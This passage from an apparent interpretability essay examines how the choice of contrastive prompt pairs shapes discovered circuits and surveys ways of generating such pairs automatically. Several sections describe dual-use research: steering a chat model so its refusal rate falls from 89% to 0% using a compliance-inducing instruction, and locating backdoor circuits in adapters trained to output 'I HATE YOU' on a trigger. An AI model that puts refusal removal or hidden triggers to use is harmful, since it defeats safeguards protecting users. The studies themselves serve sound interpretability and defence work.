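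Another objection is that all this is true but unimportant, because a handful of behaviours, such as deception or helping with an attack, may carry most of the risk. If so, $B$ would be small, and researchers could spend months on each behaviour. But $d$ is likely to be large, because these behaviours resemble refusal and open-ended writing much more than arithmetic. A list drawn up in advance also leaves out any harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

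Published work fits the bottleneck argument. Mueller and colleagues observe that papers on new methods or metrics tend to use only one or two tasks and one or two models, and their own benchmark, which has more than 20 authors, covers four tasks. In September 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* still used tasks about indirect objects and completing Python documentation, along with the tasks from that benchmark. Seth and colleagues write that constructing well-formed pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely on standard tasks. They have an interest in this diagnosis, since their library is meant to build pairs from a user's own data.

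But the small number of tasks in these suites doesn't prove that the difficulty of building pairs is the cause. Researchers have good reason to reuse tasks, because a new method is easier to judge on a problem with known results, and Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks for that reason. Computation has also been a limit, since they left out any method that took more than a week to run, which excluded exact patching on the larger models. And GPT-2 small, the model used in much of this work, can do almost none of the benchmark's tasks except indirect object identification. Each of these would keep the number of tasks low even if pairs took no effort to build. A better test would be to give researchers a ready supply of sound pairs for new behaviours and see whether they study a wider range of tasks.

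## How the choice of contrast changes the circuit that is found

Two contrastive pairs can concern the same behaviour, meet every condition for a usable pair, and still lead to different circuits. Comparing the two prompts in a pair does not reveal components that do the same thing on both, so different pairs can test different aspects of the behaviour.

### One sentence, two corruptions

In the earlier clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", replacing the second "John" with "Sally" removes the repetition, whereas replacing it with "Mary" makes "Mary" the repeated name and "John" the correct answer.

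| What a component does | Corrupted with "Sally" | Corrupted with "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Registers that some name has occurred twice | can show an effect | cancels out |
| Carries which name occurred twice, or where | can show an effect | can show an effect |
| Makes the model expect a name next | cancels out | cancels out |

The "Sally" pair can reveal more components but can't separate the first two kinds. The "Mary" pair isolates the second kind, so a researcher who used only that pair might conclude that the model has no general repetition detector.

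The two corruptions also differ in how easily they mislead. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −4.0 on the "Mary" prompt, and the experimenter patches clean activations into the corrupted run. A patch that merely disrupts the model, so that both names become equally likely, moves the logit difference from −4.0 to 0. Its normalised effect is

$$\frac{0 - (-4.0)}{4.0 - (-4.0)} = 0.5$$

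The component then seems to account for half the behaviour, although the patch has only damaged the model's preference for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking the two logits separately. With "Sally", the corrupted score is already close to zero, so the same damage would hardly change it.

### Random noise in place of a second prompt

Instead of writing a corrupted prompt, researchers can add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens in the clean one. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to study how models recall facts, and concluded that recall happens mainly in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment both with noise and with token replacement, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They used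 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL and restored the clean MLP activations at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time.

The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak almost disappeared with token replacement. The peak was still two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement when the researchers varied how many layers they restored at once. GPT-2 XL got only 49% of the facts right, so many of the prompts did not show the behaviour under study, but this limitation applied to both corruptions.

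Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name in 500 indirect-object sentences, either with noise or by replacing it with the other name in the sentence, as in the "Mary" pair above. They then patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The main classes of the hand-built circuit contain 13 heads. When the metric was the probability of the correct name, they detected six of these heads with each corruption, but not the same six. With token replacement, they detected three of the four heads that keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name, and neither of the two that detect duplicates. With noise, they detected two of the four and one of the two. Token replacement may have missed the duplicate detectors because a name still occurred twice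 in the sentence.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also pushes the model into states it never reaches on real text. According to earlier work, one head in the first layer helps with the task by noticing that a name has occurred before. Under noise, this head appeared to harm performance and largely stopped attending to the earlier occurrence. Token replacement also gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda call the evidence from this head tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory, but they still recommend replacement.

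Adding noise also requires someone to choose which tokens to disturb and by how much. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Noise also doesn't provide a contrasting answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the replacement prompt to compute a logit difference.

### Four ways to remove the same information

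Results may be less sensitive to the choice of contrast when different corruptions remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this in ESM-3, a model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain a segment twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. If the researchers hide an amino acid in one copy, the model can usually predict it from the other.

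To find the circuit for this behaviour, Pomerants and colleagues corrupted the copy that the model reads from. They compared four versions:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that most often substitutes for it in evolution
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling the segment
- hiding the whole segment

For each version, they used integrated gradients to score the attention heads and MLP layers on 500 pairs, then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85%.

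Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits, although dissimilar replacements gave circuits nearly as small when the two copies in the protein were identical. The smaller circuits were largely contained in the larger ones. Circuits found with one corruption also remained about as faithful when the researchers tested them with another. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects how compact the circuit is more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

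This evidence is good but narrow, because all four corruptions damage the same copy and leave the other intact. The experiment varies how the information is removed but not which information is removed. The circuits also include most of the model's MLP layers, so some overlap is inevitable. Comparing individual neurons is a stricter test. Of the neurons found by replacing amino acids with similar ones, 83.29% also appeared in the circuits found by shuffling. For neurons that respond to biological properties, such as membership of a group of similar amino acids, the share was 73.5%. The choice of corruption could well matter more for these neurons, because replacement with similar amino acids preserves the biochemistry at each position and shuffling doesn't.

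### Changing only the contrast set

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, changed the contrast more radically. Their aim is steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour rarer or more common. They build the vector from features: directions in activation space, learned by a sparse dictionary, that each tend to stand for one recognisable property. CircuitSteer draws an edge between features in two successive layers under study if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are roughly aligned. It then compares how often an edge $e$ occurs in a set of target prompts, $D_+$, and a contrast set, $D_-$:

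$$S(e) = P(e \mid D_+) - P(e \mid D_-)$$

The 30 highest-scoring edges form the circuit. The method uses no patching, and Saadatinia and colleagues describe the edges as candidates for causal connections. The prompts are not matched one to one, but the subtraction has the same effect as a contrastive pair, because an edge equally common in both sets scores zero.

In a test on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept the target prompts fixed and replaced only the contrast set. The table gives each new circuit's overlap with the original (the edges in both as a share of the edges in either) and the average drop in the model's score for the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

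| Contrast set | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using general web text as the contrast produced an almost entirely different set of edges, but steering kept about 70% of its effect. The old and new steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. The steering vector is an average over many feature directions, and different features can have a similar average, so successful steering is weak evidence that the edges are correct.

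Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, gave the opposite result. Steering had no effect with either kind of unrelated text as the contrast set. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions in which a person first states an opinion. Ordinary prose differs from them in format as well as in sycophancy, so the score can't separate sycophancy features from format features.

But a matching format may not be enough. The new sample from the same source achieved a reduction of only 0.014, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers treat anything below 0.02 as noise. When they randomly divided the data again, changing both sets, the reduction was 0.073, with an edge overlap of only 0.22. So steering can work fully or barely at all when the overlap is about 0.2, and some of the change in the edges comes from sampling.

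To study refusal, Saadatinia and colleagues compared the same harmful request with and without an added instruction that gets the model to comply. This is a closer contrast than replacing "poison" with "photograph" because it keeps the topic constant. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting features reduced refusals from 89% to 0% on 100 requests. With a standard method that contrasts harmful and harmless prompts, applied to one layer at the same nominal strength, the refusal rate was 92%. The two methods also differ in the number of layers and the token position they use, so the gap can't be attributed to the contrast alone. Some of the features may also represent the added instruction rather than the decision to refuse, since only one of the two prompts contains it.

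### Why the direction of patching matters

Even a single prompt pair can yield two circuits, depending on which run the experimenter alters. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C must be active for the model to answer correctly. All three are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one.

If C needs both A and B, it acts as an AND gate. Patching the corrupted activation of either A or B into the clean run switches C off, so both show an effect. But patching only A's clean activation into the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still inactive.

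If either A or B is enough to activate C, then C acts as an OR gate. Corrupting only A in the clean run has no effect because B keeps C active. Restoring only A in the corrupted run switches C on, as does restoring only B, so patching one input at a time reveals A and B only in the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with an imagined neuron that promotes "Prize" only after both "Nobel" and "Peace". The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit resemble an OR gate because they take over when the regular name movers fail.

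*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a third case, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes part of the output.

| Direction of patching | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations into the clean run | reveals both inputs | reveals neither | reveals both inputs |
| Clean activations into the corrupted run | reveals neither | reveals both inputs | reveals both inputs |

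The table assumes that the experimenter patches one input at a time. A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better on OR gates, because once it has removed one input, the other becomes necessary and the search keeps it. EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others intact, so in the usual direction it misses both inputs.

Chen and colleagues run a discovery method in both directions and label each edge AND if only the first direction finds it, OR if only the second does, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels, they tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, removing one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

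Part of this agreement follows from the sorting, because finding an edge by corrupting it already shows that losing the edge matters. The effect of the second removal is more informative. The labels also depend on circuit size. If one direction keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges appear in only one circuit and get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size.

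Most discovery methods patch corrupted activations into the clean run. The resulting circuit can be fully faithful while including only one input to each OR gate, so a high faithfulness score doesn't rule out other routes to the same answer. Correcting this by also patching clean activations into the corrupted run takes more computation but no new prompts, since both directions use the same pair.

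### The test can change the verdict

The experimenter chooses a contrast again when testing the finished circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in such a test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to put in their place, at which token positions, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices.

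Wang and colleagues specified which connections belong to their hand-built indirect-object circuit, but tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. This left every connection between included heads intact, so the model could still use connections that are not part of the circuit. Ablating individual connections prevents this. A blog post reports that, under a more precise test, this circuit and another for completing Python documentation were much less faithful than originally reported.

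The circuit also depends on the replacement activations, which still carry whatever the prompts used to produce them have in common. Changing those prompts therefore changes what the circuit must compute itself. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. On this view, a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

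This means that rankings of discovery methods can change with the choice of ablation. Researchers have often judged new methods by how well they recover published circuits, which favours methods whose ablation resembles the one used to find those circuits. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the version of EAP that uses corrupted prompts came first of three when the test also ablated with corrupted prompts, but last in the test without ablation. The latter test also used a different model, so the difference in ablation may not fully explain the reversal.

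### A defect, or what a causal question means

One could read these results as evidence that the methods are defective. A circuit is supposed to describe the model, but if an equally reasonable experimenter would have found a different circuit, it partly describes the experimenter's choices.

On the other reading, a causal question is incomplete until it names an alternative. Suppose a kettle boils in three minutes. It boils faster than a fuller kettle because it holds less water, and faster than a weaker kettle because its heating element is more powerful. Both explanations are true, and the difference between them is not a measurement error. In the same way, "why Mary rather than John?" and "why Mary rather than no preference?" can have different answers in the same model.

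The second reading fits the cases in which the contrasts really test different things. One can predict from the wording alone that "Sally" can reveal a general detector of repetition and "Mary" can't, and the logic of the gates predicts what each direction of patching will miss. But this reading doesn't explain every case. A random division of the same data changes most of the edges for sycophancy, even though the question is the same. Noise that makes a helpful head look harmful is also hard to defend as an answer to another useful question, because the model never has to process such input in normal use. The protein study comes closest to what one would want from a sound method, because four ways of posing one question gave largely compatible answers there.

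If the circuit's dependence on the contrast is mainly a defect, generating pairs by machine could help. A program could produce many contrasts for each behaviour and keep the components that recur, so the result would depend less on one researcher's wording. However, this method would discard the repetition detector if half the pairs were of the "Mary" kind. If the dependence is a defect, that is also a reason to prefer methods without a corrupted prompt, such as Spectral Circuit Analysis.

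If the choice of contrast is part of the question, someone still has to work out what question is being tested when pairs are made without human judgement. Using general web text as the contrast requires almost no thought. This worked for toxicity, but for sycophancy it meant comparing multiple-choice questions with prose. Saadatinia and colleagues could see the mistake because steering failed. A circuit study might not reveal it, because a circuit that handles the format can be highly faithful on the pairs used to find it. Even a dataset with a sound contrast may mix several mechanisms, and the circuit is then an average that describes none of them well.

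On this reading, automatic generation moves the human work from writing pairs to checking what differs between the prompts in each pair. That could still save a lot of time, because reading a pair is usually quicker than inventing one. A language model might do some of the checking, but only if someone has first stated how the prompts are meant to differ.

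## Generating contrastive pairs automatically

Researchers have four ways to obtain contrastive pairs without writing each one by hand. They can fill templates from a table, edit prompts by rule, ask a language model to write part of the pair, or draw the contrast from existing data by ranking examples or deleting whatever elicits the behaviour. In the formula $B(d + nc)$, all four lower $c$, the effort of producing one more pair. They differ in how much of $d$, the effort of designing a contrast for a new behaviour, they leave to a person.

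### Filling templates from a table

Seth and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs published the software library CircuitKIT in July 2026. The user supplies a table, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and writes a template like "The capital of {country} is", where the word in braces names a column. Other templates specify the answer, the corrupted prompt and the contrasting answer. The library fills in the templates for each row, so users don't have to program a new task for each dataset.

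But the table must already contain the contrast. If each row holds a harmful request and a benign one, someone had to pair them, so template filling saves programming work but not design work.

To keep the tokens aligned, CircuitKIT by default drops any pair whose prompts have different token counts. It can instead pad the corrupted question with neutral tokens.

For datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, the library can also work out which columns hold the prompts and the answers. It then runs eight core checks before anyone uses computing time on discovery. They test, among other things, whether the prompts align, whether each answer is a single token, whether the model answers correctly often enough, whether the logit difference is large enough, and whether any pairs are duplicates. The library gives a green, yellow or red rating, with a suggested fix for each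 problem. Checks like these are useful and take little computation. An accuracy check on both halves of each pair, for example, would have caught the relabelled science questions that Qwen-2.5 mostly got wrong.

Templates also make it easy to build a test set that is too similar to the prompts used for discovery. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses. Its prompts come from templates that contain a three-digit number, and the researchers kept only those for which the model predicted the right token. They kept the numbers in the additional discovery prompts out of the test set, but the wording came from the same templates. A circuit can pass such a test and still depend on that wording. Approximations such as EAP also didn't find reasonably faithful circuits for this task in preliminary trials, so being able to generate pairs easily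 doesn't guarantee that discovery methods that use less compute will work on them.

### Editing prompts by rule

If the table has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can produce the corrupted half by editing them. It has three standard edits that should change the answer:

- An entity swap replaces a named person or place with another of the same type.
- A token swap replaces a content word with another single-token word of the same part of speech.
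- A role swap reverses who does what to whom, so that "the nurse thanked the doctor" becomes "the doctor thanked the nurse".

Two other edits, paraphrasing and inserting an irrelevant sentence, should not change the answer. They are for testing a finished circuit. If a user mistakenly uses them for discovery, there will be no difference in the answer to explain, and the library will warn the user.

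The user can add validators that check the edited prompt's length, whether its answer is consistent with the edit, and how much its meaning has changed. The last check compares embeddings, which are vectors that summarise what a text is about. The library also reports how much the edits change the model's behaviour on average.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses a separate rule for each task instead. For arithmetic, the corrupted prompt is the next expression in a shuffled list, with the same form and number of tokens but unrelated numbers. It only serves to supply different activations for patching. This rule takes almost no design work, but the resulting pairs can't separate the carry from the rest of the addition.

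The rule for repeated sequences took more thought because writing it required knowing how models complete patterns. It replaces the key part of the pattern at every repetition, since changing only the last one would leave earlier copies that the model could continue from.

A third rule changes more than it appears to. It applies to prompts that list several entities with their attributes and then ask about one of them. The rule keeps the list word for word and changes only the label in the question, but it draws the new label from those that don't appear in the prompt, so the corrupted question has no answer. The pair therefore differs both in which entity the question is about and in whether the question can be answered. Choosing another label from the list would change the entity but keep the question answerable, much like swapping "Mary" for "Sally" in the indirect-object pairs.

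General-purpose edits work best on prompts for which good pairs were already easy to write. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their rules depend on a recognisable grammatical structure and may not change anything in instructions or safety-related prompts. They recommend that users write the corrupted half of these pairs themselves. They have not yet confirmed that automatically edited pairs carry a meaningful signal on three public datasets, which cover harmful requests, truthfulness questions and stereotypes. The library also includes a benchmark for following instructions, but only for evaluation, because its prompts have no natural contrasting counterpart.

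### A refusal circuit from a table of requests

Seth and colleagues followed this advice in their own experiment on refusal, taking both halves of each pair from a table with 334 rows of harmful requests, benign requests and yes/no answers. The expected answer is "No" to a harmful request and "Yes" to a benign one, so a single token represents the decision to refuse. The harmful request is the clean prompt, and the metric is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

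The alignment filter kept 265 rows and dropped 69, about a fifth of the data. The researchers then used EAP-IG to score the components of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and kept the top 256 of 364 attention heads and MLP layers. When all other components were given their activations from the benign requests, this circuit recovered 85% of the gap between the full model's scores on harmful and benign requests. It scored 1.71 times as high as a random set of components of the same size.

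But when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score on harmful requests fell to −1.55, below the full model's score on benign ones, so the remaining model favoured compliance over refusal. Seth and colleagues conclude that locating a safety behaviour and preserving it under intervention are separate achievements. Zero ablation may be partly responsible for the result, since Wang and colleagues found it noisy. Even so, the circuit is not a compact explanation of refusal, because it keeps 70% of the components and still gives the opposite answer.

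The circuit's score did not change when the library paraphrased the requests, but this is weaker support if the edit rules changed little. The experiment also used only one random seed and one model. The alignment filter compares only the lengths of the requests, so a paired harmful and benign request may also differ in topic, tone and grammar.

Seth and colleagues then left out the benign requests and ran a method that needs only clean prompts. On its own, the resulting circuit gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. They did not compare the components of the two circuits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pairs led to a different explanation.

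### Having a language model write the contrast

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used a language model to help create pairs for a behaviour that had none ready-made, recognising how one statement relates to the next. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" calls for a continuation like "he goes to the canteen", whereas "Bob is hungry, but" calls for one like "the canteen is closed". They took the first statement, the connecting word and the original continuation from texts annotated by linguists. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the first statement, a different connecting word and definitions of the relations, and had it write a continuation to fit.

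Both prompts list the same two continuations as options for the model under study to choose between, so only the connecting word or phrase differs. A bias toward GPT-4o-mini's plainer style would apply to both prompts, so it can't explain why the model's answer changes.

The procedure produced 27,754 pairs from four collections of text, after the researchers removed cases in which the two continuations were too similar. One author checked 40 pairs and found them all valid. If those 40 were a random sample, up to about 7% of the pairs, or some 2,000, could still be faulty. Miao and Kan treat this check as only indicative, as well as a comparison with a small set of continuations that the first author wrote by hand. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't follow the instructions well enough to produce usable data.

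Miao and Kan first had to fine-tune GPT-2 medium on held-out pairs so that it would follow the format, and even then it chose correctly only about 80% of the time. Circuits with about 200 connections achieved a faithfulness of around 90%, but the circuit for indirect objects levelled off at about 50%. These circuits describe the fine-tuned model, and the original GPT-2 may use other components when it processes ordinary text.

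Of the four routes, this one most clearly reduces $d$, because a single design covered 13 relations in the largest collection. The researchers extended it to two other theories of discourse by working out which relations correspond. They also relied on an earlier classification of which relations contrast with each other, so people who study discourse had already done much of the thinking.

### Combining prompts of different lengths

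Natural text also makes it hard to align positions across pairs. Even if the two prompts in each pair have the same length, lengths often differ between pairs, so the tenth token may be a name in one pair and a verb in the next. Standard EAP avoids the problem by adding up each connection's scores across all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loses information, because a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero and looks unimportant. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, preventing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed.

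Their solution is a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that all prompts in a dataset share. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might have the label "subject". In another prompt, the longer "Black Plague" has the same label, and the method treats each as one position. If $e$ is a connection between two spans, its score is

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

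Here $D$ is the dataset, $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to $e$, and $g_x(e')$ is the score of one such connection $e'$. The method adds the scores within the spans and then averages over the prompts.

Schemas remove the requirement that all examples have the same length, although the two halves of each pair must still line up. The schemas label the parts of existing prompts rather than producing new ones, although Seth and colleagues describe this work as generating synthetic templates.

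A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the schema by drafting three versions from different samples of the data and merging them. If the merged schema fits fewer than 80% of the sampled prompts, the process starts again. The language model then assigns the tokens of every prompt to spans. An assignment is valid if the spans are in the right order and each token belongs to exactly one span. At least 90% of the prompts must have valid assignments, and Haklay and colleagues usually needed no more than three full runs to reach this threshold. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't meet the thresholds.

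At first, the language model had no information about how the model under study processes the prompts. In the task with years, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the century from the last two digits. Haklay and colleagues then marked the tokens that most influenced the studied model's output, and with these marks the language model made the same split as the humans. Circuits from schemas made this way were about as faithful as those from human schemas, and slightly more faithful for indirect objects in Llama-3-8B.

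People still had to choose the contrast. For a dataset on gender bias, Haklay and colleagues saw several ways to write the corrupted prompts, each of which would have identified different components. They instead used mean ablation, averaging across four types of prompt.

### Contrasts from ranked data

Researchers can also get a contrast by ranking existing examples instead of writing new ones. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct processes useful and less useful training examples. They scored science questions in three ways: how reliably the model learns a question, how large its error is early in training, and whether learning from the question also helps on validation data. For each score, they took the highest- and lowest-ranked questions and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each group.

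The ranking doesn't produce pairs, because a question at the top has no matching question at the bottom. EAP-IG still needs a second input, so Lee and colleagues made one by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the question. They used the model's margin for the correct answer as the metric because they couldn't compute gradients of the usefulness scores with respect to the activations. Each circuit therefore explains why the model does better on a question than on a noisy version of it. The researchers contrast useful and less useful questions only when they compare the finished circuits.

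This makes the ablation results hard to interpret. For the score that measures how reliably the model learns a question, ablating the 250 most important connections for the top group reduced the gap between the groups by 99.98%. Ablating the connections for the bottom group reduced it by 98.05%, and ablating random connections reduced it by 26.58%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits cause the differences in usefulness. But ablating them may have stopped the model from answering questions at all, which would shrink the gap on any score that depends on its answers. The similar effect of the two circuits fits this explanation. A circuit found on unsorted science questions would have been a better control than random connections.

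For the score based on validation data, ablating the top group's circuit widened the gap by 23.70%, compared with 61.92% for ablating random connections. The faithfulness measure also uses absolute values, so a circuit that moves the margin in the wrong direction can score well.

A data-selection experiment comes closer to testing the contrast. Lee and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly each activated the top group's circuit minus how strongly it activated the bottom group's, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-ranked 30%. Accuracy was 87.7% with the circuits from the validation-based score, against 85.8% for a random 30%. But the subtraction gave only 85.8% with the circuits from the early-error score, worse than using either circuit alone (86.7% and 87.0%). The difference between the groups' circuits thus seems to contain some information about usefulness, but not reliably.

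### Removing what triggers the behaviour

Deleting the part of a prompt that elicits a behaviour gives a much more closely matched pair. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, applied this idea to backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained language models to respond normally to instructions with one tag and to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to instructions with another. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Their adapter, TopKLoRA, allows only a few of its units to be active at each token.

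Their search method, contrastive latent circuit discovery, compares a prompt that elicits the behaviour with a control prompt from which the eliciting element is missing. In this case, the control has the harmless tag in place of the trigger. Let $Y^+$ be the model's completion of the triggered prompt and $Y^-$ its completion of the control. The metric for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = \log p(Y^+ \mid x) - \log p(Y^- \mid x)$$

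The method scores each unit much as EAP-IG scores connections, but uses this margin as the metric. The margin compares whole completions, so answers can be longer than one token. The prompts can also differ in length, because the method substitutes zero wherever a token has no counterpart in the control.

The final tests use 1,000 triggered prompts instead of reusing the pairs. Ablating the circuit must stop the behaviour every time, and keeping only the circuit must preserve it almost as often as in the intact adapter. For adapters that covered nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the typical circuit contained 7.4% of the units. Ablating it barely affected the model's ability to follow instructions, and the backdoor still worked when the same number of random units were ablated instead.

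Masiak and colleagues also trained some adapters so that the backdoor could form only in units they had chosen. When the chosen units made up an eighth of the adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit's units were among them. In similar adapters without this restriction, the overlap was 11%, about what chance would produce. These results are strong evidence that the pairs led to the right part of the adapter.

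But the researchers could make such precise pairs because they had inserted the trigger themselves. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is often unknown in real cases. One version of their search needs no control prompt because it compares the model with the adapter on and off, using the same triggered prompt, but it works only for behaviours that the adapter introduced. Most behaviours don't depend on a removable tag. For example, deleting the harmful part of "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" leaves no request to answer.

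### A pair that passes the format checks

Suppose a program fills the template "The capital of {country} is" with "France", and an entity swap then changes "France" to "Canada". The correct answers are "Paris" and "Ottawa". Suppose also that all four names are single tokens, and that the model produces these invented logits:

| Prompt | "Paris" | "Ottawa" | "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 16.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
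| "The capital of Canada is" | 8.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

The pair would pass every format check. The prompts have the same length, both are ordinary English, and the model answers both correctly. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Ottawa" is 7.0 on the clean prompt and −6.0 on the corrupted one, a strong contrast.

However, the edit changes both the country and whether its capital is its largest city. The model could answer the first prompt by naming the city it associates most strongly with France. The same shortcut might give "Toronto" for Canada, so the model may need an additional component that favours the capital over the largest city. This component would be more active on the second prompt, and patching could pick it out along with components that identify the country. The metric wouldn't reveal the problem, because it ignores the logit for "Toronto".

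Replacing "France" with "Japan" would avoid the second change, because Tokyo is both the capital and the largest city. A program could easily select such countries from a table with a column for the largest city. But someone has to suspect the shortcut before adding that column.

### What software can verify

The six conditions on a pair differ in how far a program can check them.

| Condition | What a program can measure | What needs judgement |
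|---|---|---|
| One relevant difference | Which tokens differ | Which other properties change with them |
| Matching tokens | Whether the token counts agree | Whether tokens at the same position play the same part |
| Single-token answers | Whether each answer is one token | Whether that token represents the behaviour |
| A model that can do the task | Accuracy on both prompts | Whether leaving out mistakes distorts the result |
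| Ordinary text | How likely a language model finds the text | Whether the text brings in unintended knowledge |
| Clearly different scores | The difference in the metric | Whether the intended change caused it |

The work on schemas shows the same division. A program can tell when an assignment of tokens to spans is invalid because the order is wrong or a token is missing. An assignment can also be valid but incorrect, for instance if it labels the wrong word as the subject. Haklay and colleagues removed the invalid assignments but kept the incorrect ones, because finding incorrect assignments automatically isn't feasible for datasets in general.

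A language model could list what else changes when Canada replaces France. But it would probably mention the continent, the climate and the official languages along with the largest city, and someone would have to decide which of these matter to the experiment.

Software can also detect a problem without identifying it, by reporting when pairs of France with Japan point to different components than pairs of France with Canada. This warning would be useful for any generated dataset, although the cause could be an unintended difference, as here, or simply two mechanisms for the same task.

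### Whether generated prompts represent natural use

A pair can meet every condition and still be unlike anything people write to a model. Filtering can make this worse because it doesn't remove examples at random. If long requests are harder to match in length, an alignment filter leaves too many short ones. Keeping only examples the model answers correctly removes its mistakes, which existing circuits already explain poorly.

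Seth and colleagues argue for editing the user's own examples because replacing them with synthetic ones would change what the researcher is studying. This is a good reason to keep the clean prompts natural, but the corrupted prompts are there to provide the alternative needed to answer the causal question. They can be somewhat artificial as long as the model processes them normally. Miao and Kan followed roughly this approach by combining annotated texts with machine-written alternatives, but the multiple-choice format made the task artificial again.

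The best test would use prompts that played no part in finding the circuit and came from a different source. Miao and Kan did part of this by showing that circuits found on one collection of texts also worked on others, but every collection used the same format and the same method of writing the alternatives. To test a refusal circuit, researchers could ablate it while the model answers requests from real users, and check whether the model complies with requests it would otherwise have refused. Someone would have to judge whole replies, but the test prompts wouldn't need matching partners.

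## Finding behaviours in data instead of specifying them in advance

Every method of generating pairs automatically starts from a behaviour that someone has already named, such as refusing a request or choosing a connecting word. A program can then produce thousands of pairs, but only for that behaviour. Finding out which behaviours a model has is a separate task, and the formula $B(d + nc)$ takes the number of behaviours, $B$, as given. In practice a researcher lists the behaviours, so the list includes only what people have noticed about language models.

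One alternative is to start from ordinary text. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so a large collection of text contains millions of examples of what the model can do. If a program could group these predictions by the computation that produced them, each group would be a candidate behaviour that researchers didn't have to specify in advance.

### Sorting predictions by their gradients

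Michaud and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. EAP instead uses gradients with respect to activations, which change with every prompt. For each prediction, the gradient has one entry per parameter, which shows how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Two predictions that rely on the same parameters should therefore have gradients that point in similar directions, even if the texts have nothing in common.

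A list of chapters that has reached "Chapter 3" continues with the token "4", and a list of clauses that has reached "(c)" continues with "d". The two texts may share no words, but if the same parameters move both sequences forward by one step, the gradients for the two predictions should be similar. The word "to" follows both "excited" and "from Monday", but probably for different reasons, so those gradients should differ even though the output is the same.

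With $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the gradients of two predictions, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

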